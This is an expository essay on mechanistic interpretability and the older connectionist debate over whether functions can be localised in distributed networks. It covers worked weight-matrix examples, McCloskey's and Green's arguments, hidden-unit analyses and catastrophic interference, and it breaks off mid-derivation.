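# Assigning functions to sets of parameters in neural networks, and the debate over whether distributed networks can be understood

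## What it means to give a part of a network a function

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Today's language models are neural networks, as were the much smaller models of memory, reading and speech that psychologists built in the 1980s under the name of connectionism. Anyone with access to such a network can print out all its numbers and still not know how it works.

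Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap for present-day systems. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write that the field's ultimate goal is to map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. This goal assumes that particular parameters do particular jobs, which is not obvious. Some of the founders of connectionism gave reasons to doubt it, and psychologists and philosophers went on to argue over what a trained network could explain at all. By 1998, the debate about the place of connectionism in cognitive theory had lasted more than a decade (Goldsmith, 1998).

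### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, which loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of other units. Every connection between two units has a weight, which sets how strongly one influences the other, and these weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. In the usual formula, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the influence of unit i on unit u is aᵢ × wᵢᵤ, the activation of i times the weight from i to u. The receiving unit adds up these influences and applies an activation function to the total to get its own activation. With a step function whose threshold is 0.65, a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a total of 0.2 leaves it off.

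Units are arranged in layers. Connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units takes 10,000 weights, and hidden layers between them add more. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. The weights help determine which activations an input produces.

Training usually starts from random weights. One early procedure, the delta rule, calculates the error as an output unit's desired activation minus its actual activation. It then changes each incoming weight by the error times the sending unit's activation times a small constant called the learning rate. If the desired activation is 1, the actual activation is 0.4 and the sending unit's activation is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.06. Backpropagation extends the idea to hidden units by calculating how much each one contributed to the error. The general method is gradient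 descent, which repeatedly measures the error and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. Nobody assigns a function to any particular weight during this process. If weights have functions, those functions are a by-product of training, and researchers have to find them afterwards.

Language models use a more elaborate layout, the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of activations) for each token. Two kinds of layer add to these vectors. Attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which computes how much information every token should receive from the tokens before it and transfers that information. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix of weights, applying an activation function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Attention heads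 and feed-forward layers both use weight matrices, so we can ask which weights do what in both.

### Local and distributed representation

Saying what a part of a network does would be easy if each unit represented one thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Course slides from the University of Toronto define this more briefly as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons.

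That definition concerns activations, but it has a consequence for weights. A network with distributed representations stores an item in weights that can re-create the item's whole pattern of activity from a fragment of it. When the pattern is not active, it exists nowhere in the network, and the weights that can re-create it are also used for many other patterns. Hinton and colleagues therefore say that one cannot point to a particular place where the memory of an item is stored.

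This sharing makes memories hard to locate, but they thought it was worth having because it also lets the network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same weight changes will raise its estimate of the chance that gorillas like onions too. In a local scheme, the new fact would change the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's, so generalising to gorillas would require another mechanism.

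The 1986 chapter, a classic statement of the distributed view, allows coarse functions to have locations in a network but denies them to individual memories. To represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, Hinton and colleagues need two groups of units, one for who does the liking and one for what is liked. Any animal's pattern can appear in either group. "What is localized is the role," they write, and they call their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules, while two different mental images would be alternative patterns in the same module. Hinton and colleagues also warn that a theorist who has built a network with one labelled unit per concept can easily believe that she understands it, but that this understanding is often illusory if the whole pattern of interacting influences determines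 what the network does.

### Three claims in one principle

Many interpretability researchers hold that understanding a trained network requires saying which sets of its parameters do what. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly argues that reading a model's activations does not explain the computations that produced them, and that deep understanding requires understanding those computations. A parameter set may be a few chosen weights, a whole attention head, or a component, which is made up of a portion of the value of each of many weights. A set's function is what it contributes to the network's behaviour, described precisely enough to predict what will happen if someone changes the set.

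Put like this, the principle contains three claims:

1. The behaviour of the network divides into distinct roles.
2. Each role belongs to a parameter set that one can identify.
3. Understanding the network consists in knowing which roles belong to which parameter sets.

These claims are logically separate. Someone could hold that a network has roles but none of them has a location, or that every role has a location but listing the locations doesn't explain much.

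The literature mostly assumes that roles exist. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Otherwise, the paper argues, a network would have no distinct parts doing different things on different inputs, and nobody could decompose it into functional units. As partial support, it notes that in a common type of unit the activation is exactly zero whenever the total input is negative, so the weights leading out of that unit have no effect. A weight matrix can also be oriented so that multiplying it by the current activations gives zero. This shows that some weights are idle on some inputs, but not that weights sort into stable groups with one job each. The paper concedes in a footnote that one must first accept philosophically that such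 mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy size.

In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2018), the computer scientist Schierwagen states the claim about location in general form, with the brain in mind. He considers a system S with a capacity P. Functional analysis breaks P into sub-capacities P₁ to Pₙ, each necessary for P and together sufficient. Structural analysis breaks S into material parts. Localisation adds the assumption that for every sub-capacity Pᵢ there is a part Sⱼ with a property Pₖ such that Pᵢ(S) = Pₖ(Sⱼ). Under this assumption, each sub-capacity of the system is identical to a property of one of its parts.

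Neither analysis guarantees the match. Schierwagen thinks it more likely that scattered parts carry out a function jointly and that one part serves several functions, and he quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "multiple, superimposed functionality". Schierwagen concludes that cognitive science must give up the assumption that it can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart.

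To localise a function, a researcher can start with a role and look for the parameters that have it, or start with a set of parameters and ask what role they have. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of methods around this difference. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept the network might use and looks for components that correspond to it. Reverse engineering decomposes the network, proposes a function for each part, and then tests the proposal.

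A search for a role chosen in advance can miss what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Anyone who expected it to carry digits, as a person might, would have searched for parameters that did not exist. Starting from a part of the network can also fail, because that part may have no single role. Individual units and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and experiments that edit individual layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a part.

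### Two associations in four weights

How a role could have a location without belonging to any unit or weight is easiest to see in a network that one can check by hand. It has two input units, two output units and no activation function, so that its output is simply the input multiplied by a matrix of four weights:

W = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]

The first pair of numbers is the top row of the matrix, which holds the weights into the first output unit. The second pair is the bottom row, which holds the weights into the second. For the input (1, 1), the first output is 1.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 1 and the second is also 1, so the network returns (1, 1). For the input (1, −1), the same calculation gives (2, −2). The network therefore stores two associations, one between (1, 1) and (1, 1) and one between (1, −1) and (2, −2).

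Ablation, which means removing parts and observing what changes, cannot isolate the association for (1, 1) in this network. There are fifteen ways to set one or more of the four weights to zero, and all of them damage the associations for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). For example, setting the top-left weight to zero changes the response to (1, 1) to (−0.5, 1) and the response to (1, −1) to (0.5, −2), lowering the first output by 1.5 in both cases. The top-row weights contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to the first output on (1, 1), and 1.5 and 0.5 on (1, −1). For each input, neither the individual contributions nor their sum is zero, so removing one or both weights always changes the output. The same holds for the bottom row.

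But one need not divide the matrix weight by weight. It is also the sum of two components, each of which has a value in all four positions:

A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and B = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

Multiplying A by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0). Multiplying B by the same vectors gives (0, 0) and (2, −2). Subtracting A from W therefore removes the association for (1, 1) and leaves the one for (1, −1) unchanged.

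| Change to W | Response to (1, 1) | Response to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Top-left weight set to zero | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, −2) |
| Component A subtracted | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Component B subtracted | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The weights of W form a vector, (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5), in a parameter space with one axis for each weight. Component A is the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which does not lie along any one axis. The role of producing the response to (1, 1) therefore belongs to that direction in parameter space, not to any single weight.

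The two ways of asking about location now have different answers. The parameters for the (1, 1) association are those of component A, which contributes 0.5 to every weight. The role of the top-right weight is to multiply the second input by −0.5 and pass the result to the first output, whichever association is in use. That −0.5 is the sum of A's 0.5 and B's −1, so someone who examined this weight alone would get even the sign of A's contribution wrong.

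*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a companion chapter to *Distributed Representations* by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, gives an early example of this construction. Its network has four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell. One matrix of weights maps the sight of a rose to its smell, another does the same for a grilled steak, and the sum of the two matrices performs both tasks. The sum works because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are, so the weights for the rose have no effect when the steak appears. The chapter uses a simple learning rule that sets each weight in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it connects. When the patterns are correlated, this rule no longer stores every association correctly, although more sophisticated rules can.

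The same volume that made it seem hopeless to look for where a memory is stored also contained a case in which one can write a memory's contribution as a matrix and subtract it. The two are consistent, because Hinton and colleagues denied that a memory is stored at a particular connection, and W supports their claim.

A statement of a part's role must also cover inputs other than the one that suggested it. A passes on, unchanged, whatever part of an input lies along (1, 1), so it would be too narrow to say that A stores the response to (1, 1). For example, the input (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and W turns it into (1.5, −0.5). The broader statement correctly predicts that removing A will subtract (0.5, 0.5) from this output and leave (1, −1). Whether ordinary groups of weights are enough depends on which associations one asks about. They would have been enough for the inputs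 (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the left-hand column of W produces the response to the first and the right-hand column produces the response to the second.

The four weights of W are enough to refute the argument that no role can have a location if every weight takes part in everything. Schierwagen warns that functions and structural parts need not match one to one. In W, they match if the parts are A and B, though not if the parts are individual weights. But he is pessimistic mainly because he thinks decomposition fails in systems with strong nonlinear interactions. W has no such interactions, since its components simply add. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) already described networks that run straight from input to output as rather well understood. Once there are hidden layers, the effect of removing a component from one matrix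 depends on the matrices that follow it and on the activation functions in between, so contributions no longer need to add.

The example cannot show whether larger networks decompose in a similar way. Braun and colleagues argue that they do. In their view, if a network has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue, then one vector in parameter space implements it, even though the mechanism may involve many units across several layers. They argue that setting the parameters to zero along that direction should change nothing on inputs that do not require the fact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) contributes to a framework that treats a network's parameters as a sum of such vectors, few of which are used on any one input.

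### Whether locations amount to understanding

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) would consider a network only partly understood even if somebody had located every role in it. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in, say, decimal form, starts with the last digit and carries when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. Assigning functions to structures belongs to the implementation level, where they think existing interpretability work concentrates, and they argue that no single level gives a complete picture. They point out that biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but still cannot describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

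The worm is a better argument against relying on wiring diagrams than against assigning roles, because a role specifies what a part contributes and a map of connections does not. Still, He and colleagues have a point that identifying a contribution requires knowing what it contributes to. Nobody could have recognised A and B as parts of W worth distinguishing without first deciding that the network's task concerned (1, 1) and (1, −1), which is a decision about the computational level.

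Sharkey and colleagues set a more practical standard. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as finer control. Knowing the role of A meets this standard on a small scale, because it lets one predict what removing A will do. But one could also calculate that from the list of four weights, and one can find any network's response to an input by running it, so prediction alone is too easy a test of understanding. Braun and colleagues similarly argue that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate but far too long, and built from parts that each do several things. Describing a network by the roles of its parts adds understanding only if the description is shorter than the full list of weights and still predicts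 what happens when someone intervenes.

Two relevant works by the cognitive psychologist Michael McCloskey are easy to confuse. His 1989 chapter with Neal Cohen reports catastrophic interference, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new material. Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, names the chapter as one of two papers usually credited with alerting connectionists to the problem. McCloskey's 1991 article, *Networks and Theories*, is about explanation. It claims that one should not think of connectionist networks as theories of human cognition, or as simulations of such theories, although they may help in developing them.

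## Why McCloskey denied that a working network is a theory

Psychologists simulated theories on computers long before they trained networks. A theorist who had an idea of how people perform a task wrote a program that performed it the same way, then compared the program's behaviour with people's. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, follows Danny Latimer in naming two benefits. If the program works, the proposed procedure is at least sufficient for the task. Writing the program also exposes gaps in the theory that the theorist had not noticed.

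Training a network by backpropagation produces a working program before the psychologist has a theory of how it performs the task, which has to be worked out afterwards. A program can only simulate a theory that somebody already has, and this helps to explain why McCloskey, in *Networks and Theories*, would not even call networks simulations of theories.

### A network that reads aloud

McCloskey's main example was a network that turns spelling into sound, which Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) describe in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*. English makes this task difficult. For example, HAVE does not rhyme with GAVE, SAVE and CAVE, and the spelling of COLONEL gives little clue to how its middle is pronounced. Yet people can also read aloud made-up strings such as ZINT, which they cannot have memorised.

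The accepted explanation was that readers have two routes from print to speech. They can look up the whole word in a mental lexicon, which has an entry for each known word, and this lets them read irregular words such as PINT. They can also apply general pronunciation rules, which lets them read invented words such as ZINT. Coltheart, who had helped to develop this dual-route account, claimed that no single procedure could in principle read both kinds of string correctly. Seidenberg and McClelland set out to build one that could, using a network with no lexicon or pronunciation rules. They tried to build in as little of the solution as possible and leave the rest to learning.

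It had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, so the path from spelling to sound contained 400 × 200 + 200 × 460 = 172,000 weights. Seidenberg and McClelland trained it by backpropagation on 2,897 one-syllable words, after which it pronounced about 97 percent of them correctly, including most of the irregular ones. They also compared it with people. Words that people find hard tended to be hard for the network, its behaviour early in training resembled that of children learning to read, and a version with fewer hidden units produced output like that of many dyslexic readers.

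The network was worse at reading made-up words, which Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) traced to the way it coded letters and sounds. With a new coding, their networks read made-up words as well as skilled readers do and still learned the irregular words, even rare ones.

Coltheart accepted that if a network could read both PINT and ZINT by one procedure, psychologists would have to find out by experiment whether people use one procedure or two. So a working network can refute a claim that something is impossible, whether or not it is a theory.

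### The argument in steps

The argument's conclusion comes from McCloskey's abstract. The premises below are reconstructed from later writers who cite him or argue along the same lines, so the wording is not his.

1. A theory of a cognitive ability specifies how people exercise it, and separates the features of the mechanism that matter from those that do not.
2. Someone who trains a network specifies its layout, the coding of its inputs and outputs, the learning rule and the training examples. She does not specify the procedure that the trained network will use.
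3. Inspecting the trained network does not readily reveal this procedure.
4. A match between the network's behaviour and human data does not show which features of the network produced the match, or that people use the same procedure.
5. Therefore a network that matches human data is not itself a theory of the ability, or a simulation of one.

Later psychologists cite McCloskey for the demand that a network be transparent under analysis, by which they mean that we can determine which factors underlie its performance. This demand is weaker than the principle that understanding a network requires assigning functions to sets of its parameters, and nothing in the reconstruction commits McCloskey to that principle. A psychologist might meet the demand by showing that the network uses a certain regularity in English spelling, without finding out which weights are responsible.

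If a theory must specify a procedure, and training a network doesn't require anyone to specify one, then the network alone is not a theory, however easy it is to analyse. The difficulty of analysis affects how much this conclusion matters. If a modeller could work out the procedure after training, she could write it down and have a theory, so McCloskey's conclusion would be true but would matter fairly little.

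### What training leaves open

Coltheart distinguishes two meanings of "architecture". The network architecture is the arrangement of units and connections, which the modeller chose and therefore knows. The functional architecture is the set of processes the trained network uses to do the task, and it is produced by backpropagation. Whether people read by one route or two is a question about functional architecture, so knowing the network architecture doesn't answer it.

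His example is a later reading network by David Plaut and McClelland. They had designed it as a single-route model, but realised that training might have turned it into a dual-route one, with some hidden units reserved for irregular words and the rest for general facts about spelling. They had to analyse their own network to find out, and they found no such division. This did not reassure Coltheart, because the network had 100 hidden units and about 3,000 training words. About 700 of those words were irregular, so the network could not have given each one its own unit. He argued that with more hidden units it might have divided the work differently, and the modellers had chosen the number arbitrarily.

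The search for reserved units could also have missed a second route because a reading network might contain two separable processes that share every hidden unit. In the four-weight network of the previous section, two associations used all the same units and weights, yet each had its own component of the weight matrix. Coltheart's count of units rules out one unit per irregular word, but not a distributed code for irregular words, because 100 units can take far more than 100 patterns of activity.

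Coltheart also doubted that backpropagation would find the procedure that people use, because many different settings of the weights may solve the same task. Training usually starts from small random weights, so the solution may depend on an arbitrary starting point and lie close to zero, where there is no reason to expect the human solution. In his admittedly very limited experience, networks also ended up with distributed solutions even when local ones were available. He therefore recommended that psychologists first work out a functional architecture from the evidence and then wire it into a network by hand.

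That advice would rule out the kind of explanation Seidenberg and McClelland wanted to give. They attribute the network's performance largely to the English words it learned from, the learning rule and the architecture. If people learn to read under similar constraints, they may arrive at a similar solution, and a psychologist who builds the solution in by hand cannot test this. But the claim that people learn under similar constraints is a substantive hypothesis, and the network's success at reading does not establish it.

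### Identical behaviour from different procedures

Two tiny networks show why matching behaviour is weak evidence about the procedure that produced it. Both take two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each network has two hidden units, A and B, and every hidden and output unit uses a step function.

In the subtracting network, A and B both receive x + y. A has a threshold of 0.5, so it detects that at least one input is on, and B has a threshold of 1.5, so it detects that both are on. The output unit receives A − B and has a threshold of 0.5. In the adding network, A receives x − y, B receives y − x, and the output unit receives A + B. All three units have thresholds of 0.5, so A detects that only x is on and B detects that only y is on.

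Both networks give the correct answer in all four possible cases. They come apart when someone removes B.

| Input (x, y) | Both networks intact | Subtracting network without B | Adding network without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a person performed this task perfectly, both networks would match her data, but at most one would use her procedure. Collecting more answers would not help, because every input has already been tried. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, makes the general point that infinitely many theories can fit any finite set of data. Every science has this problem, so it can't by itself count against networks. The two small networks show that the problem can persist even when the data are complete, and that it can leave the person's procedure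 undetermined, which is what a cognitive psychologist wants to know.

Psychologists can measure how long people take to answer and what kinds of mistake they make, as well as whether they are right, and compare these results with a network's errors. But a network's performance may also depend on choices that its makers never meant as claims about people, such as the number of units, the activation function or the way of scoring an output. For example, Seidenberg and McClelland's central claim about reading was that one procedure could handle every kind of letter string. Their coding of letters and sounds was a means of getting the network to run, but it turned out to cause much of the network's trouble with made-up words.

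Bullinaria built reading networks that worked without the complicated coding of the earlier models. He based them on NETtalk, a 1987 program that learned to pronounce English text. His best networks scored perfectly on Seidenberg and McClelland's training words and above 95 percent on a standard set of made-up words. These results add to the evidence that a single trained network can pronounce both real and made-up words. They also mean that psychologists have several successful networks and can't choose between them by accuracy alone.

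Modellers can respond by varying the features to see which ones matter. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, describes how Plaut and Tim Shallice did this for deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning as well as errors based on a word's appearance. An earlier network had reproduced this combination when damaged. Plaut and Shallice changed the definition of the task, the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure and the method of evaluation. The pattern of errors hardly depended on these details. In all the versions, the units had learned to settle into stable patterns corresponding to word meanings, and this shared property seemed critical. Such a pattern is called an attractor because interactions among the units pull nearby activity into it.

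This is a good answer to the charge that a match with human data never shows which features of a network matter. However, the method can only test features that somebody thinks of varying. It also explains only how a family of networks behaves, and does not show that patients' brains have the same kind of attractors.

### What would justify unit 123?

Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, takes the complaint about irrelevant features much further. He compares networks with theories in which every part has a specific function. Gregor Mendel could not observe genes, but he postulated each one to account for a particular trait. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of memory contains a short-term store and a long-term store, and psychologists devised experiments to isolate the contribution of each. A grammar program needs its rule for attaching nouns because, without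 it, nouns would not be attached to noun phrases and the output would be ungrammatical.

Green then asks why a connectionist network includes unit 123. He thinks the likely answer is "No reason in particular," because the network would probably do as well without it. Suppose a network with 326 units correctly predicts how people perform some task. Nobody would conclude that exactly 326 units govern human performance, since 325 or 350 might have worked equally well. If the modeller replies that she meant only to test a general type of network, Green objects that such a vague claim runs too little risk of being proved wrong to have much scientific value.

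He illustrates this with a historian who trains a network on the circumstances of past uprisings until it correctly predicts which became revolutions. The network has 72 hidden units, which the historian calls a distributed representation of the political situation. Green says that the historian has learned very little about revolution because he cannot interpret what happens inside the network, even though the simulation works well.

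Green's argument depends on two debatable assumptions. The first is that a theoretical entity is justified by being responsible for something specific. Mendel's genes fit this description, but later geneticists found that one gene can affect many traits and that many genes can contribute to one trait, and they did not stop believing in genes. They needed a way to say what each gene contributes, which need not be a whole trait. The second assumption is that a network's individual units are the entities that need justifying. In the four-weight network, no single weight was responsible for either association, but component A was. One could justify postulating A as Green justifies the rule for nouns, by pointing to what the network would lose without it. Green's examples do not settle whether anyone can find such components in a network as large as Seidenberg and McClelland's.

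Green's own solution is for connectionists to treat their units as literal models of neurons. They would then have to give up features that neurons lack. In most connectionist networks, for example, one unit excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do. Green rejects the defence that early atomic theory also postulated vast numbers of poorly understood entities. Physicists knew roughly where they would find atoms if they could look closely enough at a piece of matter, while connectionists who deny that units are neurons have not said where in a person to look for the units.

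### Whether the theory lies outside the network

Goldsmith thinks Green looked for the theory in the wrong place. In his view, scientists put forward theories and use models to develop and test them, so the theory of reading aloud is a set of statements in Seidenberg and McClelland's article. Its terms are descriptions of how the network works as a whole, such as "attractor", rather than "unit" and "weight". Goldsmith also rejects the proposal to restrict networks to what neurons do, because he thinks connectionist theories describe procedures, which need no detailed claims about the brain.

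Anyone who gives this reply accepts McCloskey's conclusion, because if theories are statements that scientists make, no network or other computer program is a theory. McClelland (2009) later moved in a similar direction when discussing how models relate to the theories behind them, treating models as explorations of ideas, not complete accounts of cognition. The remaining dispute is over whether modellers know enough about their networks to make statements worth calling a theory.

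Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, argues that connectionist models do contribute to cognitive theory. He agrees that some people use networks merely to implement theories they already have, or as a statistical tool for analysing complicated data, but he argues that connectionism also supplies a few general principles that apply in many domains. Goldsmith reports that Seidenberg explained why this matters with a distinction borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A descriptive theory systematically describes the phenomena in one area and predicts new ones, while an explanatory theory derives them from a few concepts that have support from outside that area.

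One of Seidenberg's examples links two facts about reading. People read common words faster than rare ones, and words with a consistent spelling pattern faster than exceptions, but a word's frequency matters more for the exceptions. A single weight is enough to show how learning can produce this interaction.

Suppose a network can see only that a word ends in -AVE. A weight w runs from this ending to an output that should be 1 for the long vowel in GAVE and 0 for the short vowel in HAVE. In each round of training, GAVE, SAVE and CAVE appear once each and HAVE appears n times. The total squared error is

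3(1 − w)² + nw²,

which is smallest when w = 3/(3 + n). If HAVE appears once, w is 0.75 and the output for HAVE is wrong by 0.75. If HAVE appears nine times, w is 0.25 and the output for HAVE is wrong by only 0.25. For an ending with no exceptions, n is 0 and w is 1, so the error is zero however common the words are. A full network can also see the H and learn to treat HAVE differently, but words that share weights still pull on them in proportion to how often they occur.

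This explains something about reading without giving any weight a function beyond the one built into the example. It relies on a principle (error-driven learning with shared weights) that was not invented for reading. Green's question about unit 123 does not undermine this explanation, which would be the same for 150 or 250 hidden units. So it is possible to understand why a network behaves as it does without a list of which parameters do what.

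But the principle does not determine whether the trained network handles HAVE and GAVE by one process or two, because either kind of network could have learned by reducing its errors on shared weights. It would also hold for many learning systems that are nothing like a person. Seidenberg's explanation covers how training gives rise to the behaviour, but it does not answer Coltheart's question about functional architecture, which concerns how the finished network produces that behaviour.

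### Networks as laboratory animals

McCloskey still saw a use for networks. According to Green, he compared them with animal models, the animals that scientists study to learn about people. Experimenters can do things to a rat that would be impractical or unethical to do to a person, then extend the results to people. They have even more freedom with a network, and they know its exact structure, which nobody knows for a human brain.

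Green makes two objections. The first is that rats resemble people in physiology and evolutionary history, so scientists have grounds to expect the same laws of conditioning to hold for both, but nobody has comparable grounds for expecting a network to resemble a person. The two small networks above support this objection. They behave identically on every input, yet an experimenter who removed B from the subtracting network would draw the wrong conclusion about what removing B does to the adding one. Matching behaviour therefore doesn't show that a network and a person work alike, and a modeller needs independent reasons to think they do.

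Green's other objection is that experiments on networks aren't empirical. A network is a formal system, so its behavior follows necessarily from its definition, and running the program is like asking a mathematician for the answer. This is true, but it does little to show that the experiments are uninformative. Nobody knew what Plaut and Shallice's networks would do until they ran them, and a scientist can learn from a derivation that she could not have done in her head.

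The objection about resemblance is also limited, because it concerns only what networks can teach us about people. A researcher who wants to know how a language model itself works does not have to draw conclusions about humans from it, as researchers do with animal models, but she still has to find out how the trained network does its task.

### Reading the hidden units

The difficulty of that problem was partly an empirical question, and people had begun to investigate it before McCloskey wrote. Goldsmith cites a series of these studies against Green's picture of a working network that nobody, including its maker, understands.

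Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", it had to produce the right relative. Each person had a single input unit, and all 24 fed into a group of six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and in one run it got the other four right. He then looked at the weights into the six hidden units. Although the inputs did not explicitly encode nationality, generation or family branch, one unit had learned to separate the English people from the Italians, another responded to a person's generation, and another to the branch of the family.

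This is a successful localisation claim about weights, made simply by looking at them. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Each input unit stood for a named person, so each weight into the hidden layer had an obvious label. Hinton had also invented the families and knew which distinctions would be useful. A researcher would have neither advantage in a network whose input is a distributed code, or in a layer further from the input.

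Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg needed a less direct method for NETtalk, which took seven letters at a time as input and used 80 hidden units to work out the sound of the middle one. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as C pronounced as in CAT, they averaged the activations of the hidden units over many examples. They then grouped the pairings whose average patterns were most alike. The vowels separated from the consonants, and similar sounds lay near each other within each group. Stephen Hanson and David Burr (1990), in *What Connectionist Models Learn*, analysed several large networks and argued that connectionism was distinctive because it allowed researchers to study how learning and representation affect each other. The commentator John Rager replied that the analysis needed to go deeper.

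Green remained unconvinced that hidden units had any interpretation worth finding. He had trained a network, LOGINET2, on 80 percent of the standard transformations of propositional logic, and it carried out the remaining 20 percent correctly without further training. He claimed that the activity of its hidden units could not be described in logical terms. But failing to find a description is weak evidence that none exists. István Berkeley and colleagues reported in 1995 that plots of hidden-unit activations could reveal interpretable bands that a researcher would miss by looking only at each unit's average activation.

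Green does draw a distinction that limits what these studies could prove about people. In a diagram of an atom, a circle stands for a proton, and the proton doesn't stand for anything, but a belief is about something. We can therefore ask both what a hidden unit carries information about and what it corresponds to in a human mind or brain. Hinton answered the first question for his nationality unit, but even if his answer was entirely right, the unit might correspond to nothing in a person who knows the two families.

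For someone who wants to understand the network itself, the studies refute the strong claim that trained networks are beyond interpretation. They do not show that interpretation is easy, and most of them describe activations rather than what particular weights do. Sejnowski and Rosenberg retrained NETtalk from different random starting weights and got quite different final weights each time, but the hidden activations fell into much the same groups. That should ease Coltheart's worry that an arbitrary start leads to an arbitrary solution, at least for the broad organisation of sounds. However, a correct account of what the weights do in one trained NETtalk could not simply be applied to another.

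## Catastrophic interference and what it shows about shared weights

An account of what a network's weights do can go out of date, because later learning changes them. In a network with distributed representations, the weights that change also hold older memories. Connectionists had always expected new learning to damage some of what a network had already learned, but they often described the damage as mild or easy to avoid. McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this assumption in 1989, two years before McCloskey's article on networks and theories.

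### Sums and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen trained a network with 50 hidden units to add single digits. They first trained it on the 17 sums that include a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2, while still testing it on the first set. Within one to five trials of the new training, accuracy on the first set fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. After five more trials it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero.

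Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated the experiment in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and gave more detail about the early decline. Accuracy on the ones fell to 57 percent after one run through the twos and to 30 percent after two. The measure was lenient, counting an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right number than to any other number's pattern. Performance got worse when training on the twos began even for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both of McCloskey and Cohen's sets.

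When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two sets of sums during training, the network learned them all. It was therefore large enough for both sets, and the interference came from the order of training.

People also forget old material when they learn new material, but less severely than these networks do. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Their subjects forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it when their performance on the second list had levelled off.

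McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task. Some of its input units indicated which list to recall from, so the lists did not contradict each other. The network learned both lists when they trained it on both at once. When they trained it on one list after the other, it lost almost all of the first before it got anything in the second right. When prompted for a word from the first list, it tended to produce something like the word from the second. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, giving the network extra practice on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes reduced the interference enough.

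Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. Such a network can model recognition if an item counts as familiar whenever the output closely matches the input. Ratcliff's networks also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, and sometimes they got worse. This can happen without forgetting, because a network that becomes good enough at copying will also copy items it has never met, and so "recognise" them.

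### How a new pair damages an old one

In a network without hidden units, one can calculate the damage exactly. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and we train it on a new pair with input x_new and target t. In matrix form, the delta rule changes the weights by

ΔW = η (t − W x_new) x_newᵀ

where η is the learning rate, the bracket is the error on the new pair and the superscript T turns x_new into a row. If we now present an old input, x_old, the output differs from what it was before by

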